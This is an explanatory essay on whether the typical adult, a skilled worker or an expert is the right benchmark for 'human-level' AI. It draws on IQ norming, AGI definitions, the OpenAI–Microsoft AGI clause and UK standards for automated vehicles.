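# Is the average person as capable as "human-level" AI implies?

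## What "human-level" means and what an IQ score measures

Researchers, companies and journalists call an artificial intelligence (AI) system "human-level" at a task when it performs the task about as well as a person does. People's abilities differ widely on most tasks, so a system that matches a typical adult on tax law may still be useless to a tax lawyer. Nobody can check a claim that a system is human-level without knowing which people, which task and what conditions it refers to. The same problem affects debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, because definitions of AGI differ on who those people are.

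The human score on a well-known exam for language models depends heavily on which people are tested. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, scored 34.5%. The estimate for experts, about 89.8%, combines the scores of strong test-takers in separate fields with educated guesses where there were no data.

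A model at 60% is therefore above one human level and far below the other. Gopher, the language model described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), scored 60.0%. At the time, it would have been accurate to say either that AI had beaten people at a broad academic exam or that it was thirty points short of them. Models have since passed the expert estimate too. The top score on the *MMLU* page of CodeSOTA, a benchmark tracker, is 92.4%. The best models now score above both human levels on this exam, but for several years the result depended on which level was used.

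IQ does little to clarify what "human-level" means, even though it puts everyone on one scale with the average person at 100. The problems come from how test publishers make that scale.

### From raw score to IQ

IQ stands for "intelligence quotient" because the first IQs were a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age. The term now covers any standardised score on an intelligence test, as *The Science of Human Intelligence* (Haier, Colom and Hunt) explains. The standard adult test in the United States is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose fifth edition (WAIS-5) came out in 2024. Its full-scale IQ combines seven subtests, including vocabulary, pattern puzzles and the ordering of digits from memory. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the publisher first gave the test to 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, in proportions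 that closely matched the US census on sex, ethnicity, education and region. These people are the reference sample, and the scores of everyone who takes the test afterwards show where they stand relative to it.

Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, describe the usual conversion. The tester adds up a person's correct answers to get a raw score, then finds what share of the reference sample of the same age scored lower. That share is the person's percentile. The next step is to find the point on a normal curve (the symmetrical "bell curve") that has the same share of its area to the left. Statisticians write the distance of that point from the middle as z, in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean. The last step only relabels the axis:

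IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Suppose a 30-year-old answers 41 of 60 questions correctly and outscores 84% of her age group. On a normal curve, 84% of the area lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so her z is 1 and her IQ is 115. Someone who outscores about 98% of the group is two standard deviations above the mean and gets 130. Someone exactly at the mean has a z of 0 and an IQ of 100.

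The woman's IQ of 115 expresses only her rank among her peers. If the publisher had used harder questions and she had answered 22 correctly instead of 41, but still outscored 84% of her peers, her IQ would again be 115. The score also doesn't mean that she is 15% more intelligent than the average person. Even the bell curve comes from the test makers, who choose the mix of easy and hard questions and set the scoring to produce it. Haier and colleagues contrast this with height, which also roughly follows a bell curve but can be measured with a tape for one person without reference to anyone else.

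### Why the average cannot be high or low

The average IQ is 100 because test publishers set it there. If every adult in a country could suddenly solve twice as many problems, publishers would test a new sample, rescale the scores and still report an average of 100.

A slower version of this has happened. Through most of the last century, Americans gained about three IQ points a decade on any fixed set of norms, a rise psychologists call the Flynn effect, so publishers re-norm their tests every ten to fifteen years. At that rate, an average person today would score about 115 on fifty-year-old norms, near the 84th percentile. Researchers haven't settled whether people became more capable in daily life or mainly better at this sort of test. The rise may also be slowing. Winter and colleagues put it at 1.2 points a decade for US adults, though their main comparison uses only 186 people who took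 both the old and new editions of a test.

Age norms similarly hide differences between age groups. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) scored everyone in the WAIS-5 reference sample against people aged 25 to 34. People aged 85 to 90 averaged 77.8, about the 7th percentile of the younger group, whereas they average 100 against their own age group. The gap was much smaller for verbal knowledge (91.7) than for speed (73.2), and some of it may reflect generational differences rather than ageing, since the study compared different people at one time. Alan Kaufman, who co-wrote the study, had already objected to age norms in *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* (2021). He proposed scoring adults against all adults for certain purposes, arguing that they compete with one another regardless of age. The resulting scores would still measure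 a person's standing relative to other people.

IQ is a norm-referenced score, which ranks a person against other people. Judging whether the average is high or low for some purpose requires a criterion-referenced score, which records what tasks a person can do. Lenhard and colleagues give the example of a child who must read a text aloud within a time limit and with no more than a set number of errors. The child passes or fails regardless of how classmates do. Surveys of adult skills report some of their results in this form. In 1992, for example, 52% of American adults could tell from an almanac table whether oil exports had risen or fallen.

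Most AI benchmarks start out closer to this second kind. A score of 60% on MMLU is the share of a fixed list of questions answered correctly, and it doesn't depend on how well people do on the same questions. It becomes a claim about human level only when someone compares it with a human baseline, the score of a sample of people on the same test. The claim then depends on who was in that sample, just as an IQ score does, but benchmark developers usually don't match their samples to a census as IQ test publishers do.

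### The general factor

Psychologists take IQ seriously, even though it only ranks people, mainly because rankings on very different tests tend to agree. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed the pattern to a general factor, which he called g. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) cites a re-analysis of more than 400 studies that found the same pattern. Scores correlated positively every time, and a general component accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more.

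Much of the variation in scores is not shared across tests. *Pathfinder*, a paper on a game-like test of g, cites a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between diverse tests was about 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At that correlation, a person who scores at the level of IQ 130 on one test would be expected to score about 109 on another, which is still above average but by much less. The variation that tests don't share comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skill at the particular test, and measurement error.

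The general factor predicts some things well and others weakly. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence tests at about age 11 and national school examinations at 16. The link with mortality is much weaker, at 0.15 to 0.2, but consistent across very large samples. An influential 1998 estimate put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51, and a later revision of twentieth-century data lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis of 153 samples from this century, puts it at 0.22, or 0.16 before statistical corrections. Researchers still disagree about how large those corrections should be. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.22 means that general ability accounts for about 5% of the differences in job performance (the square of the correlation).

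Nobody knows what g is. It may reflect a single property of brains, but it need not. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) defends a theory in which there is no general ability. On this theory, different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, several of which control attention, and the overlap alone is enough to produce the correlations between test scores. More important for this question, *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* points out that almost all the evidence for g concerns differences between people, and that one person's day-to-day variation in performance follows a different pattern. So g describes how people in a population vary, and it does not follow that each person has some amount of it in their head.

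A machine's IQ score is hard to interpret. A person's score on pattern puzzles is evidence about abilities the test didn't measure, because the abilities are correlated among humans. We can't assume the same correlation in machines. In 2003, a program of about 960 lines of code beat the human average on some IQ tests but could do nothing else.

Language models have something like a general factor of their own. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and attributes 75% of the variation in scores to a single factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the average correlation between eight benchmarks is 0.82, far above the 0.30 typical of human tests. This is probably partly because popular benchmarks resemble one another more than the subtests of an IQ battery do. The factor also compares models only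 with one another, so it doesn't show that a model with an expert's score in chemistry has a chemist's common sense. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has tried to place humans and models on one scale, points out that a person who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a simple question about where things are in a room, while AI models routinely get the harder question right and the easier one wrong.

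### Mean and median

"Average" can mean either the mean, which is the total divided by the number of people, or the median, which is the value with half the people on either side. The two are equal on an IQ scale because the scale is symmetrical by design. They differ for any skill that most people never learn and a few learn very well.

If nine out of ten adults know no Korean and the tenth is a native speaker who knows 20,000 words, their mean vocabulary is 2,000 words, which describes none of them, and their median is zero. Skill in chess, programming and contract law is distributed roughly this way across the adult population, as are most skills that people train for and get paid for. A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that most people do not know the rules of chess. If that is right, a machine that only knows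 how the pieces move would be above the median human but could still lose to nearly everyone who plays.

A typical adult here means a person at or near the median on the ability in question. For skills with a skewed distribution, the median can be so low that exceeding it means little. The same commenter suggests comparing AI with the median human after a month of training, which sets a higher standard using the same median person.

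### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about human-level AI tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

*Stupider Than You Realize* (Hanson, 2009) argues that clever people overestimate what typical adults can do, and that a surprising share of the public fails simple reading tasks. Others reply that exam-like tasks miss much of what ordinary people do well.

Which people AI should be compared with depends on the purpose of the comparison, so surveys of adults cannot settle the question. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that any definition of general intelligence should include at least the average human, since otherwise nearly everyone fails it. One reader replied that the achievements that matter come from abilities most humans lack, which suggests comparing AI with skilled workers and experts. A third camp would replace the single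 level with an ability profile, which gives a separate score for each ability.

The third question is what this implies for work. Some hold that many professional tasks are easier to automate than people assume, and others that jobs involve a great deal that no test measures. Answering the other two questions does not settle this one. Many adults misread a table that a model reads correctly, but we can't conclude anything about accountants from that, because they are not typical adults when it comes to reading tables.

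The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this last confusion in 2026. It estimated that leading models had passed average humans on technical and scientific benchmarks in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. A reader objected that this could not be true in any ordinary sense, because people at all three levels still had jobs. The lab replied that its claim was about accuracy on closed-ended test questions, and that a model with an expert's score could not necessarily replace the expert.

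## The case for judging AI against the typical adult

On most exams, the typical adult is the lowest human level a model can reach. Some writers argue that it is also the right one. We credit ordinary people with general intelligence, so a machine that does as well as they do over a broad range of tasks should get the same credit, even if it wouldn't impress an expert. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

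1. Ordinary adults have general intelligence.
2. A machine shouldn't have to do more than a person does to earn the same description.
3. The best current models do at least as well as ordinary adults over a broad range of cognitive tasks.
4. Therefore, the best current models have general intelligence, at a human level.

The argument relies largely on holding people and machines to the same standard. Everyone misremembers things, and hardly anyone produces original science. Sceptics often object that models make things up or haven't produced original science, but if either failing showed that a machine lacked general intelligence, it would show the same about nearly every adult.

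### Who makes the argument

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made this case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), when ChatGPT was less than a year old. They admitted that the models of the time invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. But they thought that fixing every flaw, including the flaws people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project. They were also wary of a "modern Turing test" proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, which most adults would surely fail because it requires turning $100,000 into $1 million online.

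The breadth of the new models impressed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Earlier AI systems did one job each. MYCIN, from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and Deep Blue played chess. The 2023 models could discuss almost any topic in dozens of languages, and could attempt tasks their designers had never planned for if a user described the task or gave a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded that these models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that someone can pose it in words and measure the result. They compared the models to ENIAC, which we still call the first general-purpose electronic computer even though today's computers far outclass the 1945 machine. In January 2026, the writer Robin Sloan similarly argued that generality has arrived, even if we'll never know which model got there first (reposted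 in Willison, 2026).

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Erika Johnson, who described the comment for their university, explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that large language models (LLMs) have met the lower two, and that few people meet the highest. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

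Of these writers, only Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, names the median. New York Magazine's profile *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) quotes him as defining AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". The phrase annoyed people, and the profile called it tone-deaf. Miessler (2023), in *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, made the more practical objection that a co-worker of median IQ would fall short of a solid programmer or scientist. In his fuller wording, given in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire*, Altman describes a remote co-worker who can learn to be a doctor or a competent coder, which partly answers Miessler's objection.

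Altman's standard is therefore higher than it sounds. The median adult can't practise medicine, but Altman asks for a system that could learn to. Chen and colleagues ask for less in this respect. In a passage that a reader quotes on the philosophy site Daily Nous, they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. They say a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals, so a system could pass their test and still be a poor co-worker.

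### Babble and autopilot

Two blog posts from before ChatGPT support the argument by suggesting that much of what ordinary people say and read takes little intelligence.

In *Better Babblers*, the economist Robin Hanson describes writing as knowing which words go together. Low-order correlations, as he calls them, link only a few items, such as a word and the one that tends to follow it. Other knowledge is hard to break down this way because it depends on a deeper structure of concepts. After eighteen years of grading essays, Hanson thought the median student mostly learned low-order correlations. When he set an exam question whose correct answer differed from the one that the usual word associations suggest, most students got it wrong. He called talk that relies on such associations "babbling", and found it in polite conversation, inspirational lectures and punditry. He expected machines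 to get better at babbling and to start producing passable imitations of weak student essays.

Sarah Constantin took up the idea in February 2019, after OpenAI published samples from GPT-2, an early language model. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, she reports that every sample looked normal when she skimmed it. When she concentrated, she noticed that unicorns named for their single horn had four horns in one news story, and that scientists in another passage rebuilt a president's brain using tissue from his chest. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find flaws even when she asked them to look. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot".

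Constantin also doubted that conversation reveals much about a person's reasoning. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but most couldn't solve a simple maths problem, and those who could hadn't seemed any brighter. Several readers said they could tell quite quickly how clever someone was. Constantin granted that her experience was probably less universal than she had assumed, and suggested that those readers might ask more probing questions than she did.

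Both posts rely on personal experience, and neither measures how often people babble. Constantin's title also limits her claim to people who are not concentrating. A person who misses the four-horned unicorn while skimming may well catch it on a careful reading, as she did. So the posts are better evidence of how people usually behave than of what they can do, and "human level" could reasonably mean either.

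They weaken the objection that language models "only" match patterns, since a good deal of human talk may work the same way. But they also weaken some of the evidence for AI. If skimming readers could take GPT-2's writing for a person's, passing for human in conversation is weak evidence of ability. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took a later model, GPT-4.5, for the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the actual humans. Given Constantin's post, it's hard to know how much of that result was due to the model and how much to how closely the judges were paying attention.

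### What one person can do alone

People who say that AI can't match "humans" often have in mind things like the moon landing, which no single person could have achieved. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that our species owes its achievements less to individual brainpower than to knowledge that people inherit, improve slightly and pass on. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been living largely on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people knew how to prepare safely, but they failed to work out the method for themselves.

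On this view, comparing a model with "humanity" overstates what any individual can do, because no one person could reproduce the achievements of a whole civilisation. An engineer who designs rockets relies on centuries of other people's mathematics and the work of thousands of colleagues. Without them, she might do no better than Burke and Wills, the explorers who died in the Australian outback in 1861.

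The argument supports comparing AI with an individual, but that individual needn't be the typical adult. A heart surgeon is also one person, and she too learned her skills from others. Models depend on inherited knowledge at least as much as people do, since developers train them on text that millions of people wrote. Anyone who discounts human achievements because people learned from one another should discount the models' achievements similarly.

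### Whether success on many tasks shows generality

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that models match people over a broad range of tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), a rebuttal to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, within about a week of their article. After the *Nature* comment, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, so even a long list of high scores doesn't show how a system would cope with something unfamiliar. They cited a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The skill carried over to pictures the birds had never seen, but it wasn't flexible reasoning.

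They also describe a study that asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. This matters for the equal-standards premise because Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that models "hallucinate" by pointing out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Even if people and models made the same number of mistakes, a person who knows when she is unsure would be easier to rely on.

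Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that passing a law exam tells us less about a model than about a person. When a person passes, we assume that she can handle related questions that weren't on the exam. We have less reason to assume this of a model, because developers often train models on the very types of question in the exam.

The defenders' main reply is that we judge other people the same way. We decide whether a colleague understands something by what she says and does, without looking inside her head, and the evidence builds up over time. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig add that if passing a test isn't enough, critics should improve the test instead of insisting that the system work in a particular way.

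In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the idea that it is a bias to take into account where an answer came from. He thinks it is reasonable. He imagines an enormous table listing a suitable answer to every possible typed question. A machine that looked up its answers there would pass any test of typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. He also notes that a quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but wouldn't be if you knew that people had spent years making convincing fakes.

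Maudlin is right that the same score can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. That is a reason to test machines on more kinds of task, especially new ones, but not to require them to outperform people. At least in mathematics, evidence about new problems has emerged since the critics wrote. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attributed the mathematical results of the time largely to rapid search and recombination of known techniques, and noted that some of the solved problems had been obscure. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution, generated by an internal model, to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof stands up to outside scrutiny, the demand for original results, which would disqualify almost every adult, will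 no longer disqualify the best models in mathematics.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limit their claim to tasks that someone can put into words and score, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. A model could beat ordinary people at every task of that kind and still be poor at the rest of what they do. Daniel Story, another philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion, noticed a related problem in the *Nature* comment. Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics say that some of those tasks need a body, they call this an anthropocentric bias and point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Hawking is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence requires movement. But a standard defined by what humans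 can do is already anthropocentric, and it's hard to see why it should leave out tasks that involve moving around and handling things.

Removing those tasks leaves a narrower claim, that models are at human level in work people can do through a screen. Altman's definition makes this restriction explicit by referring to a remote co-worker. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the comment, criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. The difference matters because a system could be generally intelligent without matching people at most cognitive tasks.

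### Untrained people and trained machines

A typical adult may fail a test simply because she has never studied the subject. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay on what AI progress reveals about people, considers the exams FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, which are extremely hard even for specialists. A typical adult probably couldn't answer a single question on either. The essay still rejects the typical adult as a baseline. Most adults outside Canada can't name the leaders of its ten provinces, it argues, but naming all ten wouldn't make someone superhuman. It proposes calling a performance on an exam superhuman only if nobody on earth could do better, even after careful preparation.

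A model's failure usually has a different explanation. Developers have already trained it on vast amounts of text about almost every subject, so lack of study is unlikely to explain why it gets an easy question wrong, and it doesn't fail out of boredom or haste. This makes the comparison unfair in both directions. A model that beats an untrained adult at tax law may only have read more tax law, and one that loses to the same adult on a simple puzzle may have a real gap in its abilities.

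A model's score also depends on the conditions of the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. A tester who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what the model could do, much as an exam score can understate the ability of a person who hasn't revised.

Defenders of the typical-adult standard can answer the training objection in two ways, but the answers conflict. They can follow Altman and compare the model with what a median person could learn to do. That is fairer to the person, but it sets a much higher standard, and most of the evidence about typical adults concerns what they can do now. Or they can judge people and models alike by present performance, however it was acquired. Chen and colleagues reason this way when critics object that models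 need far more examples than children do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year. By the same logic, though, a median adult who never learned chess is a bad player, and beating her proves little.

The objection is weaker for everyday tasks such as reading notices, following conversations and checking prices, because nearly all adults have had years of practice at them. When a typical adult fails at one of these tasks, lack of opportunity is a less likely explanation, so her performance is a fairer yardstick for a machine. In law, programming or medicine, her score mostly reflects her choice of a different career.

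### The September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two prominent people in the industry said that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported Huang's statement on 8 September. Nvidia had supplied more than 100,000 of the chips that trained the model. Huang had already declared the arrival of AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

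The AGI Society, which publishes research on general intelligence, examined both statements two days after Revell's report. It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It noted that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra with a long list of proposals. One of these, by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, sets ten very different tasks and counts success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society found results for Astra in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and science, but nobody had directly evaluated it on some other proposed abilities. It also cautioned against crediting Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a more capable internal model. Astra's part was to formalise and verify it.

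Without a definition, it is unclear whether Huang and Brockman were comparing Astra with a typical adult, a skilled worker or an expert. Astra's scores don't settle this either. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where a typical adult would be expected to score zero, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Altman's median co-worker would be an obvious comparison for the AutomationBench score, but that would require testing such a person on the same tasks.

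## The case for judging AI against skilled workers and experts

The argument for judging AI against skilled workers and experts is that anyone deciding whether to use it for a task needs to know how it compares with the person who would otherwise do the work. A system that could remove an appendix or audit a company's accounts only as well as the typical adult would be useless to a hospital or a company, because the typical adult can't do either job. One can accept this argument and still think ordinary adults are intelligent.

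The right person to compare an AI system with depends on how it will be used. A firm that wants to hand over routine bookkeeping needs a system about as good as its bookkeeper. A specialist who wants a second opinion on a rare tumour gains little from a system that knows less than she does, so she needs one that matches an expert. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer would otherwise write to her landlord without help, so a system much less capable than a good lawyer might still help her.

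Even within one profession, "as good as the people who do the work" is ambiguous, because it could mean meeting the minimum standard to practice or matching the median practitioner. Half of all surgeons are below the median surgeon but are still allowed to operate. A licensing exam sets a minimum, so requiring a machine to match the median professional holds it to a higher standard than a new recruit. The best-known definitions of human-level AI and AGI handle this ambiguity differently, and some barely address it.

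### Which human each definition picks

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested in 2005 that an "employment test" should replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Programs pass Nilsson's test if they can "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His test therefore compares machines with the people who hold each job, and "acceptably" suggests the level an employer would tolerate.

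In lecture slides from 2008, Nilsson's list of jobs included office jobs such as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, which a system can't do without a body. *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks the employment test as more demanding than one that requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nilsson later estimated a 50% chance that, by 2050, AI would be able to do about 80% of jobs at least as well as people do.

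OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It doesn't specify which humans, but presumably it means the people who do the work, since outperforming someone who can't do a job has little economic value. "Outperform" could still mean doing slightly better than the median worker or better than nearly all of them.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind were much more explicit. Their "Levels of AGI" scale, proposed in *Position*, ranks a system among adults who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare its English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms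 everyone. The lowest level for AI, "Emerging", covers systems that equal or somewhat outperform an unskilled person.

The comparison group can greatly change a system's rank. Imagine a town of 1,000 adults, 100 of whom play chess. A program that beats 50 of the players and all 900 non-players is at the 95th percentile of the town but only the 50th percentile of its chess players, so on this scale it is Competent at chess.

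Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold at about the Exceptional level, which seems high. The charter's wording could also support a lower threshold. If its "humans" are median workers, a system that did slightly better than the median in most occupations would qualify, and it might only be Competent. Morris and colleagues also note that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They would count a system as AGI once it had demonstrated the required abilities, even if the law or public opinion kept it out of the workplace.

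Probably no single person meets the Competent standard either. A median accountant is unlikely to also be a median programmer, let alone a median translator and tax lawyer, because each skill takes years to learn. The standard is closer to a description of what a workforce can do. That may suit an employer with many kinds of job to fill, but it requires more of a machine than any one person can do.

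*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) again measures AI against an individual, setting the bar for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It explicitly rejects a superhuman standard that combines everything educated people know between them. Dan Hendrycks, who also led the MMLU paper, wrote it with more than thirty co-authors, including Gary Marcus.

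Hendrycks and colleagues use a test with ten parts, each worth 10 points, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It got 4 out of 10 for visual processing and zero for storing new long-term memories, and its total was 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the score for each part as well as the total, because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store new long-term memories.

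In *A Definition of AGI*, a score of 100% describes a "well-educated" person who has mastered all the tested abilities, and plenty of people with degrees would presumably fall short. The definition therefore sets a higher bar than the typical adult, but it doesn't cover whether a system can do a job. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, rates *A Definition of AGI* highly for specifying precisely which human it compares AI with, but notes that it leaves open whether a system can pass by answering prompts or must also act on its own, which most employers would want to know.

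GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023, shows how much the choice matters:

| Standard | Human it picks | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Ordinary people, over a broad range of tasks | Passes |
| "Emerging" level of Morris and colleagues | An unskilled person | Passes |
| "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues | The median adult who has the skill | Fails overall; passes on short essays and simple coding |
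| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Fails, with 27% |
| OpenAI's charter, as Morris and colleagues read it | Nearly the best people at each kind of work | Fails |

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig disagreed with Morris and colleagues about whether GPT-4 was AGI, but they largely agreed about what it could do. Both groups knew that GPT-4 was versatile and that it made elementary mistakes. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth isn't enough for AGI if a system can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct.

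### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies", so the two companies needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive versions of the clause. According to documents reported by the news site The Information, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors.

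A test based on economic value involves no comparison with people. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology could pass such a test, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

In October 2025 the companies agreed to new terms, published by OpenAI (2025), that require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed the declaration, OpenAI's revenue-sharing arrangement with Microsoft would end, although payments would be spread over a longer period. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Its rights to models and products would continue until 2032 either way.

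The announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain what they should compare a system with. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how they were supposed to decide. If a system outperformed most workers but had a poor memory, the panel could have accepted it under the charter or rejected it under the test in *A Definition of AGI*.

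The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention a contractual test for AGI or the panel, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect.

When OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced "the AGI era" in September 2026, a panel no longer had to review the claim. Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

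Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, linked the announcement to the charter's definition. Testing the announcement against that definition would mean comparing Astra with workers across most of the economy. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also questioned another OpenAI description of AGI, as systems "generally smarter than humans", asking "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

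### Choosing a human driver

Regulators of self-driving cars have to answer Johnson's first question, because they must decide whether a vehicle may use public roads. In 2020 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, consulted on three possible standards. The law could require a self-driving car to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause accidents through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver.

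The United Kingdom chose a version of the first. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improving road safety in Great Britain overall. British law already judged people similarly. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below it.

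The government had explained in a 2022 policy paper, *Connected and Automated Mobility 2025*, that it wanted a higher bar than the average driver because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or under the influence of drink or drugs. A bus company wouldn't keep a driver who was occasionally drunk on shift just because her overall record matched the national average. The average is also a poor guide to a typical driver. Most drivers have no crash in a given year, so the mean crash rate is higher than the median driver's.

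However, the crash rate of a careful and competent driver is harder to measure than that of an average one. Police reports can show how many crashes happen per mile on a city's roads, but not how many would have happened if everyone had driven carefully.

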